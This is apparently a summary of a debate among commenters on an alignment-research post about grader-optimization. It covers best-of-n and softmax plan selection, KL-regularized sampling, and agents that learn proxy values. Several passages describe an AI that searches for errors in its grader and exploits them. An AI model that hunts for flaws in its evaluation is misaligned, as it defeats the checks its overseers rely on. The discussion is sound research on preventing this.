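Several commenters doubted that the design can be avoided. Planning means considering possible actions and preferring those that look better, so any capable planner seems to need some kind of grader. One thought that human brains choose plans roughly this way. Another argued that if planning is useful, people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans, and researchers will have to learn to make them safe.

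Turner replied that an agent can use a grader without making high grades its main goal. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't searching every possible plan for the one that triggers the strongest feeling of fun. He thought planning was mostly a matter of generating a few sensible plans, and that a reflective agent would avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. A commenter answered that people already fall for scams and cults even though their search is this limited, and that a more capable AI would search more. Turner agreed that the risk existed but thought it much smaller for an agent that wasn't looking for errors.

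Best-of-n selection supports part of each position, since the risk is small with a few proposals from a good source but grows with their number.

One commenter expected an AI that maximizes fully to outcompete one that doesn't. Turner expected the opposite, because a full maximizer must work to protect its evaluations from its own search. Another commenter said that an agent with uncertain estimates should use softmax, which picks plans at random but favours those with higher scores. This helps when scores are close, but if an overrated plan scores 10 points above an alternative, softmax at its standard temperature of 1 still picks it over the alternative more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

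Some commenters suggested sampling plans from a model of plausible behaviour and using the grader only to adjust their probabilities. If $p$ is the model's distribution and $u$ the grader's score, the policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(u) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ is

$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{u(a)}.$$

This shows that such sampling can be the solution to a maximization problem over distributions instead of single plans. One commenter expected that sampling an essay in praise of a company from a language model would give reasonable text, while searching for the highest-scoring text might give the word "good" 600 times. The safety of sampling still depends on $p$ and on the size of the scores, since a heavy-tailed score could outweigh even a very low probability.

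Trying to give an agent the right values may only move the problem from the grader to the agent's values. Training could reward plans that produce pictures of diamonds, and the agent might then value the pictures. Turner replied that an agent that values diamonds will try to avoid mistakes about them, while an agent that values high grades will look for mistakes in the grader. This difference holds if the agent has learned to value diamonds. An agent that has learned to value pictures has no reason to treat that as a mistake and will search for good ways to produce them.
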